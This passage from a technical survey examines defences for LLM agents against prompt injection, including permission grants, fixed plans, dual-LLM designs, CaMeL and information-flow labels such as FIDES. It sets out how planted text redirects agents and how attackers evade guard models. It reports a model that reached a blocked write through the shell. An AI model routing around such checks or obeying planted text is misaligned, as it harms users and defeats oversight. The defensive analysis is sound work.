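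The rest of the design depends on this record being correct. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the grants "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as before. All 45 legitimate actions failed when they left out permission to send data.

Veski and colleagues measured how well models translate requests into permissions, using synthetic tasks and 1,217 tools. They compared a language model, GPT-oss-120B, with a smaller model that matches the wording of a request to descriptions of the tools and selects at most ten:

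| Result | Language model | Matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that received every permission they needed | 37.4% | 90.9% |
| Requests that received none of them | 53.0% | 2.1% |
| Granted permissions that the task did not need | 58.4% | 75.6% |

The language model's poor result may be due more to that model and its two-step procedure than to language models in general. The matching model's errors show that any method faces a trade-off between withholding needed permissions and granting unnecessary ones. With a maximum of three permissions, only 67.7% of requests received everything they needed. Raising the maximum to 60 increased that figure to 96.9%, but 95.4% of the granted permissions were unnecessary. At these rates, the design only limits how much excess privilege an agent can get, although Veski and colleagues describe it as enforcing least privilege. The test also covered only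 the choice of tools, so a correct grant could include the payment tool without restricting whom the agent may pay.

If a model writes the grant from the user's request before it reads anything else, an outsider's text cannot influence the grant. That protection lasts only if the grant then stays fixed, as ScopeGate requires of its policies.

Model-written rules can also be too strict. Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which the model writes its own policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap, because Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted. But Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, and a developer cannot read users' requests in advance.

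A model could propose a grant and leave the riskiest parts for the user or a company rule to confirm. Tran-Truong and colleagues require this confirmation for every new outside destination. For the week's invoices, the user or rule would have to confirm every receiving account the company doesn't already have on file, because outsiders wrote the documents that contain the account numbers.

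## Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

An outsider's text cannot change a plan, or a grant, that was fixed before the agent read that text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of building agents using an example in which a user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox and a calendar to send today's schedule to the user's manager, John Doe. Strangers can put text in the calendar by sending invitations. An ordinary agent that has read the calendar chooses its next action with that text in its input, so it might send the schedule to someone else, or abandon the task and do something different with the mailbox.

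### What a fixed plan protects

The agent can instead commit to a plan before it opens the calendar:

1. Read today's calendar entries.
2. Send an e-mail to John Doe, with a blank where the body will go.

The software then runs only these two steps. A planted instruction can't add a step or change the recipient, because the model chose the steps and the recipient after reading only the user's request.

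The email's body is still open to attack. The model has to fill it in from the calendar, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that text planted there could change the message in any way. The message could leave out a meeting or include a link to a fake login page, and John Doe would receive it from a colleague's real account. The agent is still a confused deputy, since the attacker had no permission to send mail from that account, but the attacker now controls only one argument of one call.

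The plan protects the choice of recipient only if the address comes from a trustworthy source. If the user just wrote "my manager", the agent might have to look up the address in an old e-mail. The plan would then specify only where to look, so whoever wrote that e-mail could choose where the schedule goes. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, note that such an attack needs no planted instruction, because the agent can follow the user's intended steps exactly and still pass on a value an attacker chose.

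### Four designs, from rigid to flexible

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Four of the patterns form a series, each able to handle more varied requests than the one before.

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model picks from a list of actions that the developer wrote in advance, and it never sees their results. For example, one action could copy the day's calendar entries into an e-mail to the user's manager. The manager would read any text that strangers had put in those entries, but no model would. However, the agent could handle only requests that the developer had foreseen, which might not include sending just the afternoon's meetings.

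*Plan-then-execute* is the fixed plan described above. The model can combine tools in ways the developer did not foresee. It also receives the results of each step, but it can use them only to fill in values the plan left blank.

The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A *privileged* model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them, so the schedule request would run like this:

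1. The privileged model requests the calendar entries. The software stores them and shows the model only a name, SCHEDULE.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to turn SCHEDULE into a readable list. The software stores the list as MESSAGE.
3. The privileged model requests an e-mail to John Doe with MESSAGE as the body. The software inserts the actual text when it sends the e-mail.

Planted text can still cause the quarantined model to put the wrong items in the list, but that model cannot call a tool, and the privileged model never receives the text.

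In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before any of it runs. Sending John Doe the schedule takes three lines, which read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and send the result. A program can also contain loops and conditions, so the agent could handle a request to send every team member a separate schedule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still alter the message to John Doe.

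### CaMeL

CaMeL (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known code-then-execute system. As Girrens and Wang describe it, CaMeL also records where each value in the program came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against each tool's policy before the tool runs. An e-mail policy could require the recipient's address to come from the user. An address that a stranger planted in an old e-mail would then fail the check, even though the program itself was correct.

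The CaMeL paper calls these records "capabilities", but they are labels on data. Unlike a capability in Hardy's sense, such a label does not give the program holding it the right to use anything.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list several limits of the design:

- *Trusted requests:* CaMeL assumes that the user's message is harmless, but users may paste in text that an attacker wrote.
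- *Unchecked answers:* CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the agent tells the user, so a summary can repeat a planted instruction to a person who might follow it.
- *Side channels:* outsiders can learn secrets from how a program behaves. If a program fetched a public web page once for each of the day's meetings, the owner of the page could count the meetings.
- *Cost:* a second model makes the agent slower. With GPT-4 taking one to two seconds per request, checking ten e-mails one at a time could take more than ten seconds.
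- *Upkeep:* a company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain a policy for each one.

Faster models will not remove the limits on trusted requests and side channels. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They attribute many of the failures to its treating all untrusted data as equally risky, and propose sorting actions into three tiers. Software would allow read-only actions after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation of changes within the user's own files, and require multi-factor approval for irreversible or externally visible actions. Sending e-mail belongs to the strictest tier, so the user would have to give that approval every time the assistant sent John Doe a schedule. Tallam and Miller work for a security company, SentinelAI, and do not test the proposal on CaMeL.

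They also state that CaMeL by default rejects any tool call with an argument that contains untrusted data. This default would block the schedule e-mail. It also conflicts with the warning from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, since planted text could not alter a message that CaMeL blocked. With a separate policy for each tool, the developer can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body.

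### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control replaces such hand-written records with a small set of labels and uniform rules for combining them. FIDES, the guarded design that Costa and colleagues ran on the Paris hotel task, attaches two labels to every piece of data. An *integrity* label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label marks it as public or secret.

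When an agent combines data, the result gets the *join* of the labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers all the sources:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

A trusted secret combined with untrusted public data is therefore untrusted and secret. Everything a model writes gets the join of the labels on all its input, because nobody can tell for certain which parts the model used.

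A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists. Suppose John Doe may see the user's budget meeting but not a medical appointment. A schedule that contains both has the label

{user, John Doe} ∩ {user} = {user}

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about putting these ideas into products, describes a case with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some e-mails. One, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures. A reply the agent writes after reading both has the label {Alex}, so the software will not send it to Marco without asking.

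Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against two policies:

- *Trusted action:* a tool with consequences may run only if the decision to call it came from trusted data, and so did its arguments.
- *Permitted flow:* a tool may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

A basic agent with these labels would fail to complete the schedule request. Once the calendar entries enter the conversation, everything the model writes from then on is untrusted, including the request to send the e-mail. The trusted-action policy then blocks the e-mail, whether or not anyone has planted an instruction.

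FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, much as the dual LLM pattern does, but only when the data would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The model can still see trusted parts of the same result. Since the model never reads the strangers' text, its tool call remains trusted:

send e-mail [trusted] (recipient [trusted], body [untrusted])

Costa and colleagues let a developer relax the trusted-action policy for particular arguments, so this e-mail can go out with an untrusted body.

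The medical appointment still violates the permitted-flow policy. Making data available to people who could not read it before is called *declassification*. In their later work, the Microsoft researchers let a tool that sends data run if either policy is satisfied. The schedule would then go to John Doe, because the decision to send it came from the user and not from an invitation. This is *robust* declassification, which an attacker cannot trigger. But the policy cannot detect whether the user remembered that the appointment was in the calendar. A developer who required both policies would prevent such accidental disclosures, but would also block many that users intend.

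### Revealing an answer without the text

Suppose the user asks the agent to send John Doe the schedule only if there is a client meeting today. The next step depends on calendar entries that are hidden from the planner. The planner could reveal them, but that would make the conversation untrusted.

FIDES lets the planner ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a format, such as true or false. The software enforces the format by blocking any token that would break it. The planner then reads only the answer. An attacker who misleads the quarantined model can, for example, make the agent send a schedule on the wrong day, but cannot use a true-or-false answer to name another recipient.

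FIDES adds the data's format to the label. A true-or-false answer carries less information than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. A policy can therefore accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source but reject free text from it. Accepting the answer is a form of *endorsement*, which means treating untrusted data as trusted for some purpose.

The labels do not track the total information in several answers. Joining two true-or-false labels gives another true-or-false label, even though two such answers can distinguish four cases and twenty can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million. A developer should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the format of each answer.

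With FIDES, outsiders can also still learn things from whether the agent makes a call, such as whether there was a client meeting today. Costa and colleagues chose to track direct copying but not this indirect influence, because preventing both would in practice forbid nearly all visible actions after an agent had read anything secret. The full provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proved safe covers indirect influence on protected data, but only in their small language.

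### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the guarantee, and the variables preserved some of the agent's usefulness:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
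|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic planner with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

They report that, with the policies enforced on both planners, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The 8% is in percentage points, from averages of about 50% and 42%. The unprotected planner averaged 84%, so in this test security lowered the completion rate by more than a third.

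The perfect security result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test the policy checks, but a developer does not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because they measure a protected agent that works alone against an unprotected one that no company would leave unsupervised. Real products usually ask the user before a consequential action, so a defence should also get credit for the approvals it makes unnecessary.

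Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, tells the model which labels and policies apply. Before the model reveals a variable, it must write a short plan explaining why this is necessary and which tools it will call afterwards. The model can also ask the user to endorse the hidden data. If an e-mail contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

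| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks without help as the basic agent did with unlimited help, but only with a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES (42.5% compared with 50.3%) and needed three times as many approvals. It also cost about four to six cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with about one cent or less for the basic agent with labels.

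On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that people always reject a harmful action. This assumption is riskier for endorsements than for approvals. If the user overlooks a planted instruction in the to-do list, the agent treats it as trusted for the rest of the task, whereas a mistaken approval lets through only one call. But a user who gets seven requests is more likely to read them carefully than one who gets 52.

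Prudentia has no equivalent option for declassifying a whole piece of data. Whether private data should be shared depends on who will receive it and why, so the user approves each call separately. A user may be happy for John Doe to see the medical appointment without wanting the agent to treat it as public.

### Over-labelling

A much simpler rule is the one that David C cites from Willison and Bista, which limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If the agent reads text from several people, the rule amounts to an intersection:

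agent's authority = user's ∩ first author's ∩ … ∩ last author's

A single invitation from a stranger would therefore block the schedule e-mail, just as the reviews would block the Paris booking. Under a literal reading of the rule, the agent could not even open the next calendar entry, because the stranger has no access to the calendar.

The rule works better when a developer applies it to each model instead of to the whole agent. In the dual LLM pattern, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. A second, privileged model reads only the user's request and keeps the user's authority.

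Labels can cause a milder version of the same problem through *over-labelling*, where data gets a more restrictive label than its sources justify. If the agent reads one untrusted invitation and then writes a note based only on the user's instructions, the note is still labelled untrusted. Since joins can only make labels more restrictive, by the end of a long task the agent tends to be allowed to do very little.

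Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that when a label blocks a call, the agent cannot unblock it by reading more. It needs outside help, such as approval for that one call from someone with the right authority, or a trusted program that removes the secrets from the data.

The agent can also avoid the problem by reading untrusted data in a temporary branch. APPA copies the conversation into the branch, where the agent reads the calendar. The software discards the branch after it returns one value from a fixed set, and the main conversation keeps its earlier label. This resembles the restricted answers in FIDES, except that an agent with tools can work in the branch. A misled agent can still return a false value from the set, and discarding the branch does not undo any actions the agent took outside the conversation.

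APPA also checks what a tool call is about to read. A single tool that reads the calendar and e-mails it to someone would pass a check based only on what the agent had already read. APPA works out the label the conversation would have after the call, and refuses a disallowed call before the tool reads or sends anything. No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA. Agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the setting.

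Finer tracking would reduce over-labelling. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a model's answer, then has the model regenerate the answer from only those messages. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model did not see the other messages when writing it, though untrusted text may still have influenced which messages the method kept. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tracks both data that appears in an output and data that affects a decision without appearing, and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. Scores can allow more harmless actions, but they replace a guarantee with an estimate, and attackers can look for text whose influence the estimate misses.

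Strict labels still reduce the number of tasks that newer designs complete. SPA, from August 2026, writes a complete plan for each request and checks all the labels in the plan before running any tool. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but enabling the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to plans that passed untrusted results to tools requiring trusted input, something many legitimate tasks involve.

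SPA's treatment of memory is more promising. SPA stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description, such as "calendar entries for Monday". If the user asks on Tuesday to send Monday's schedule to John Doe again, the planner can use the entries without reading their text. On a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. With the label checks on, later requests still used the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases.

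### Labels in products

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions, and none let users label data by trust. Wang and colleagues think the barrier to labeling is that labels do not match how users think about security.

Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework the following month as an experimental feature. Tool developers assign the labels there, so users do not have to understand them. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in GitHub's tool server and Copilot command-line agent. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but a private repository can contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's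 bug report that an employee copied in, and the agent would trust that text.

The Agent Framework has a more serious weakness, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its results as trusted and public. If the calendar tool were unlabelled, the agent would trust strangers' invitations and be allowed to send the medical appointment to anyone. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but more tasks would fail until developers labelled their tools.

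### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that existing benchmarks make designs with fixed plans look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan while working. Costa and colleagues' percentages for tasks that depend on data work out to 20 of the 97. To classify tasks, Li and colleagues asked whether an agent could predict all its actions from the user's request, while Costa and colleagues asked whether a single sequence of calls and a single answer would work whatever the data contained. By either count, a fixed plan suits most of the benchmark's tasks.

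Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires the agent to change its plan and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Agents protected by CaMeL or either of two other defences that depend heavily on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Two detectors of planted instructions, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced task completion almost to zero because they often failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

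A program can handle some of these cases with conditions, and FIDES can handle more by revealing restricted answers. Both work only if someone can list the possible next steps in advance. When the text contains a step nobody expected, the agent has to either read the text and lose authority or ask the user.

Suppose John Doe is on leave, and a note in his shared calendar asks colleagues to send their schedules to Ana Silva instead. A human assistant would probably follow the note. An agent with a fixed plan would send the schedule to John Doe, who will not read it for two weeks. But an agent that follows such notes would also follow one from an attacker, which could be worded identically.

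The difference is who wrote the note. Costa and colleagues let an integrity label list everyone who could have written a piece of data, instead of marking it only as trusted or untrusted. A policy could then let only John Doe redirect messages meant for him. If other people can edit that calendar, the label would list them too, and the agent would have to check with the user before writing to Ana Silva.

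## Which operating-system principles carry over to agents

Fixed plans, labels and narrow grants apply rules to agents that operating-system designers first wrote down in the 1970s. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles in 1974, drawing on experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder published eight:

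- *Economy of mechanism:* keep the design as simple and small as possible.
- *Fail-safe defaults:* refuse access unless a rule permits it.
- *Complete mediation:* check every access to every object.
- *Open design:* do not rely on attackers being ignorant of how the protection works.
- *Separation of privilege:* where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- *Least privilege:* give every program and user only the privileges the job needs.
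- *Least common mechanism:* minimise the machinery that users share.
- *Psychological acceptability:* make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and they described them as warnings, not absolute rules. Security practitioners adopted only some of them. Smith (2012) wrote in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples, but simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

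### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues in detail for applying operating-system principles to agents. Its threat model treats the language model as untrusted, whether a harmful action results from planted text, an ordinary error or a misaligned goal. The attacker can control some of the web pages, documents and tool results that the agent reads, but has not broken into the trusted computing base, which must withstand the model as well as the attacker. A forbidden request does not count as a security failure if the software blocks it.

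The paper matches eleven published attacks, including SpAIware and the attack on DeepSeek's chat site, with five principles. Least privilege and complete mediation come from the 1975 list. Tamper resistance is one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. "Secure information flow" concerns where data may go after a program has read it, and "human weak link" requires designs to allow for mistakes by users, administrators and developers. The paper's table and its descriptions of the attacks give slightly different counts:

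| Principle | Attacks marked in the table | Attacks according to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

The difference comes from three attacks, on ChatGPT's memory, the code editor Cursor and the browser agent ChatGPT Operator.

The researchers assigned these marks themselves after the attacks had happened. They did not build the missing protections and repeat the attacks, so the table shows that the principles can explain the failures, but not that applying them would have prevented the attacks. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger, whose blog is among the paper's affiliations.

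The paper lists an information-flow violation for every attack, partly because it uses the term broadly. It defines the principle mainly as keeping sensitive data away from untrusted places, but in two cases it describes the violation as the agent accepting instructions from an unverified source.

None of the eight principles from 1975 directly covers information flow. Saltzer and Schroeder treated controlling data after its release as a separate and more demanding kind of protection, which they called "putting strings on information". They found that few systems offered it and that the mechanisms were incomplete. Their principles mostly concern who may access a file, but many attacks on agents succeed after that check, when an agent allowed to read the file sends its contents to someone else.

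### Refusal by default and a small checker

Under fail-safe defaults, a user who is not on a file's access list cannot open the file. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this default because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in and may go unnoticed.

An agent can follow the same principle by running a tool call only if a policy allows it and treating any error as a refusal, as ScopeGate does. The principle carries over almost unchanged because it concerns the checking software, not the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested it on Claude Code and Codex, which can both use a second model to approve actions. The paper simulated five failures of the approving model, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both agents blocked the action every time,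 after one to three minutes of retries.

Developers can still choose the opposite default, as Microsoft did when its Agent Framework treated results from unlabelled tools as trusted. The principle is also an argument against filters that look for forbidden phrases.

Economy of mechanism matters because flaws in protection software have to be found by inspecting the code. Ordinary use does not reveal them, since people rarely try improper ways of getting in during normal work. Inspection is feasible for a program that compares a payment's recipient with a list, but not for a language model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore considers preferring a small, deterministic policy engine over a model judge to be a direct application of the 1975 principles.

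This principle also applies to the checker, but Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) caution in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that moving functions out of an agent's core improves security only if those functions end up with fewer privileges. Otherwise the developer moves the complexity elsewhere without reducing any component's authority.

### Checking every route

An operating system can check nearly every attempt to read a file because programs have to go through its system calls. Agents often have several routes to the same file. Li and colleagues found that in the least restricted mode of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the file tool blocked writes outside the project folder but a shell command could write there. When they gave the task to a real model, with no attacker involved, it used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked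 the write.

The check ran outside the model and worked correctly, but it covered only one tool instead of the whole program. A sandbox enforced by the operating system, which Codex uses in its stricter modes, should also cover the shell. Agents therefore still need complete mediation, but a general-purpose shell makes it harder to achieve.

Saltzer and Schroeder add that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents usually lack this, so an agent could check every call against the account's permissions and still be a confused deputy.

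### Intentions and clicks

A user may not want an agent to reveal anything about a planned merger. The operating system can detect that a program has opened a network connection, but not whether the data it sends concerns the merger. This mismatch between what a policy means and what the enforcing software can detect is called the *semantic gap*.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which every low-level check succeeds. A planted instruction can arrive inside a correctly formatted tool reply, or an agent can use false information from its memory when writing to a file it is allowed to change. Neither breaks a rule about files or network connections.

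Ordinary computers reduce the gap by enforcing different rules at different levels. The operating system decides which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies each website receives. Agents tend to turn a plain-language request straight into low-level actions, with no intermediate level where a rule would make sense. The problem is especially clear for an agent that operates a browser by clicking and typing, because a click at the same point on the screen can open a menu on one page and delete an account on another.

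Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to web requests. Whatever the agent clicks, an action such as posting a comment has to reach the website as a request, and the request shows what the action is. The method depends on the website's developers to supply information about what their requests mean. It also does not check whether the comment reveals a secret. A complete defence needs low-level checks that the agent cannot avoid and higher-level checks that correspond to what the user cares about.

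### Least privilege when the job changes

An Android app usually has a narrow purpose. Its developer can choose permissions from a fixed list, and the user can review them before using the app. An agent's purpose depends on what the user asks for next.

In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on a GitLab issue saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open the issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no access to the rest of GitLab or to anything else in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs to write comments.

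The software could clear the conversation and derive new permissions from the new request alone. That is secure, but the agent loses the context of the earlier work. If the software keeps the conversation, strangers' text from the issue may influence the new permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder called changes to authorization during use "a severe complication", and such changes occur in almost every agent session.

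Current products often do not narrow permissions at all. Li and colleagues tested sub-agents in three coding tools and found that, in all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, built a design called AgentSandbox around least privilege and three other principles. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. A filter gives the temporary agent only the personal data it considers necessary, and other filters check what goes in and out. They compared this with having no defence and with a simpler *tool filter*, in which the model selects the tools a task needs before starting it. These are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, with GPT-4o:

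| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 83.8% | 58.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.9% | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| AgentSandbox | 4.3% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The paper's text gives 58.84% as the attack success rate without a defence, but its table shows that this figure is the share of tasks completed under attack.

Even the crude tool filter stopped most attacks, though it made many legitimate tasks fail. AgentSandbox blocked more attacks and kept the agent more useful. But the test used only one style of attack text, and Nasr and colleagues found that such results reveal little about attackers who adapt. AgentSandbox also stores its learned data-sharing rules as prompts, which a model has to follow. Of its filters, only the one for messages to and from outside services uses fixed rules.

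### Turning a request into a policy

Software can enforce a precise policy reliably, but users rarely write one. Several systems have a model translate the user's words into formal rules, usually without any check on the translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a correct translation would require. Let N be the user's wishes in ordinary language and P the formal policy. The two must agree on every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

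N permits *a* in *s* ⇔ P permits *a* in *s*

If P permits more than N, an attacker may be able to do something the user never allowed, and if it permits less, legitimate tasks fail.

Nobody can check this condition directly. A wish such as "do not share sensitive data" leaves open what counts as sensitive and who may see it. Even with agreed definitions, something has to judge what the user's words permit in each situation, and any automatic judge of ordinary language will sometimes be wrong. Agents can combine tools and visit any web address, so there is no complete list of actions to test. The user's wishes may also change during the task.

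The paper proposes three more modest goals, which it presents as open research problems. Developers could fix the meaning of important terms in advance. They could restrict how people write requests and policies, so that the two can be compared more reliably. They could also look for translation methods with a known limit on how far a policy can depart from the request. Veski and colleagues' tests suggest that this departure is now large, since most of the permissions their models granted were unnecessary.

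Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make errors if they have to translate their protection needs into "a radically different specification language". A model can do the translation for them, but then somebody has to check it.

### A model as the second key

Saltzer and Schroeder compare separation of privilege to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. For an agent, one model could propose an action and something else could approve it.

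Using a second model to guard the first protects the user only if a single deception cannot defeat both, and the guard may be open to the same manipulation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers optimised one piece of text against the main model and another against the guard model, and the combination got past both.

Li and colleagues found that the approving models in Claude Code and Codex both receive the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes. The one in Codex also receives tool results and the agent's justification. When the researchers proposed harmless actions, the approving model in Codex accepted all 30 and the one in Claude Code accepted 14 of 15. The researchers did not try to get a harmful action approved, so these figures do not measure how well the models resist an attacker.

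They also judged common defences against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Rules in the system message fail all three, because the model may not follow them, planted text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect. Training a model to rank some instructions above others partly meets the requirement that the check always applies, but fails the other two. Software outside the model can meet the first two requirements, and some can also meet the third. These ratings come from analysis, not from attacks on each defence.

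A fixed rule or a person is therefore a better second check than another model. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that separating the roles of planning, approving, executing and auditing actions reduced attack success from 98.3% to 30.8%, and that adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. But the system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

Adding checks does not always help. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that one layer of defence can weaken another. In the single case where Claude Code's approving model refused a harmless action, the refusal message included a note that the agent could try another tool. After a correct refusal, the same note could lead the agent to an unchecked route.

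### Protection that people will use

Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy to use and should match the user's own idea of what needs protecting. Asking for approval before every tool call meets neither requirement, because it causes approval fatigue and many of the requests concern commands that users do not understand.

Pirch and colleagues compare this with the permission requests on mobile phones, where users tended to grant more than an app needed. They recommend permissions that are specific, understandable and tied to behaviour the user can observe. A request to send Tuesday's meeting times to John Doe would meet this standard better than a request for access to e-mail. They also argue that an agent should be secure by default, since most users don't know how to configure it safely.

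The aim applies fully to agents, but they need a different way to achieve it. An operating system can usually ask the user about a known type of access to a known file, whereas an agent's software first has to work out which parts of a plan the user would care about.

### Two objections

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons to keep controls outside the model even if models are better trained. First, requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the model may misjudge what the user authorized. Second, a model's behaviour can vary between runs, and a small change in the input can produce a forbidden action. The paper accepts that training and filters can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls add expense, slow agents down and prevent some tasks from being completed.

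The point about variation is convincing when a single failure would do serious harm. The point about ambiguity is weaker, because someone or something still has to interpret the request to write the policy. A written policy still helps because people can inspect that interpretation before the agent acts on it, and planted text cannot change it later.

The opposite objection is that outside controls will fail as models become more capable, because an agent will eventually find a weakness in whatever confines it. In the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a shared service acted for AI agents in ways that went beyond the purpose of their access. The paper argues that this happened because the principles were only partly applied, and that it does not show containment to be ineffective in general.

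That explanation is plausible, and the principle of least common mechanism directly addresses the risks of shared services. But after almost any breach, someone can name a principle that the designers failed to apply. A company therefore can't use the explanation to judge how likely its own controls are to hold against a capable agent. The paper acknowledges that such controls are difficult to build and validate, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

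Its better argument is that people can improve explicit policies in a predictable way. They can read the rules, check them against a specification and tighten them without losing earlier protection. If a new policy P′ permits only some of the actions that P permitted, then

P′ ⊆ P

and everything that P blocked stays blocked, provided the enforcement still works and the rules keep their meaning. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. This argument gives a reason to keep outside controls even if models improve, but it does not show that any particular control will contain them.

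### Agents as operating systems

Some researchers go further and describe the whole agent as an operating system, though they disagree about which parts correspond. Andrej Karpathy compares the model to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which would put the part that is hardest to verify at the centre of the trusted computing base. Pirch and colleagues instead treat the model as an untrusted user, tools as system calls, and the software that runs the loop as the kernel. Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor and examine the software around it. The last two analogies are more useful for security because both place protection outside the model.

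Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on four personal agents. The attacker either supplied a *skill*, a package that adds functions to the agent, or was another person allowed to chat with it. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts:

| Agent | Approach | Successful | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
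| IronClaw | Security first | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very small core | 7 | 8 | 1 |
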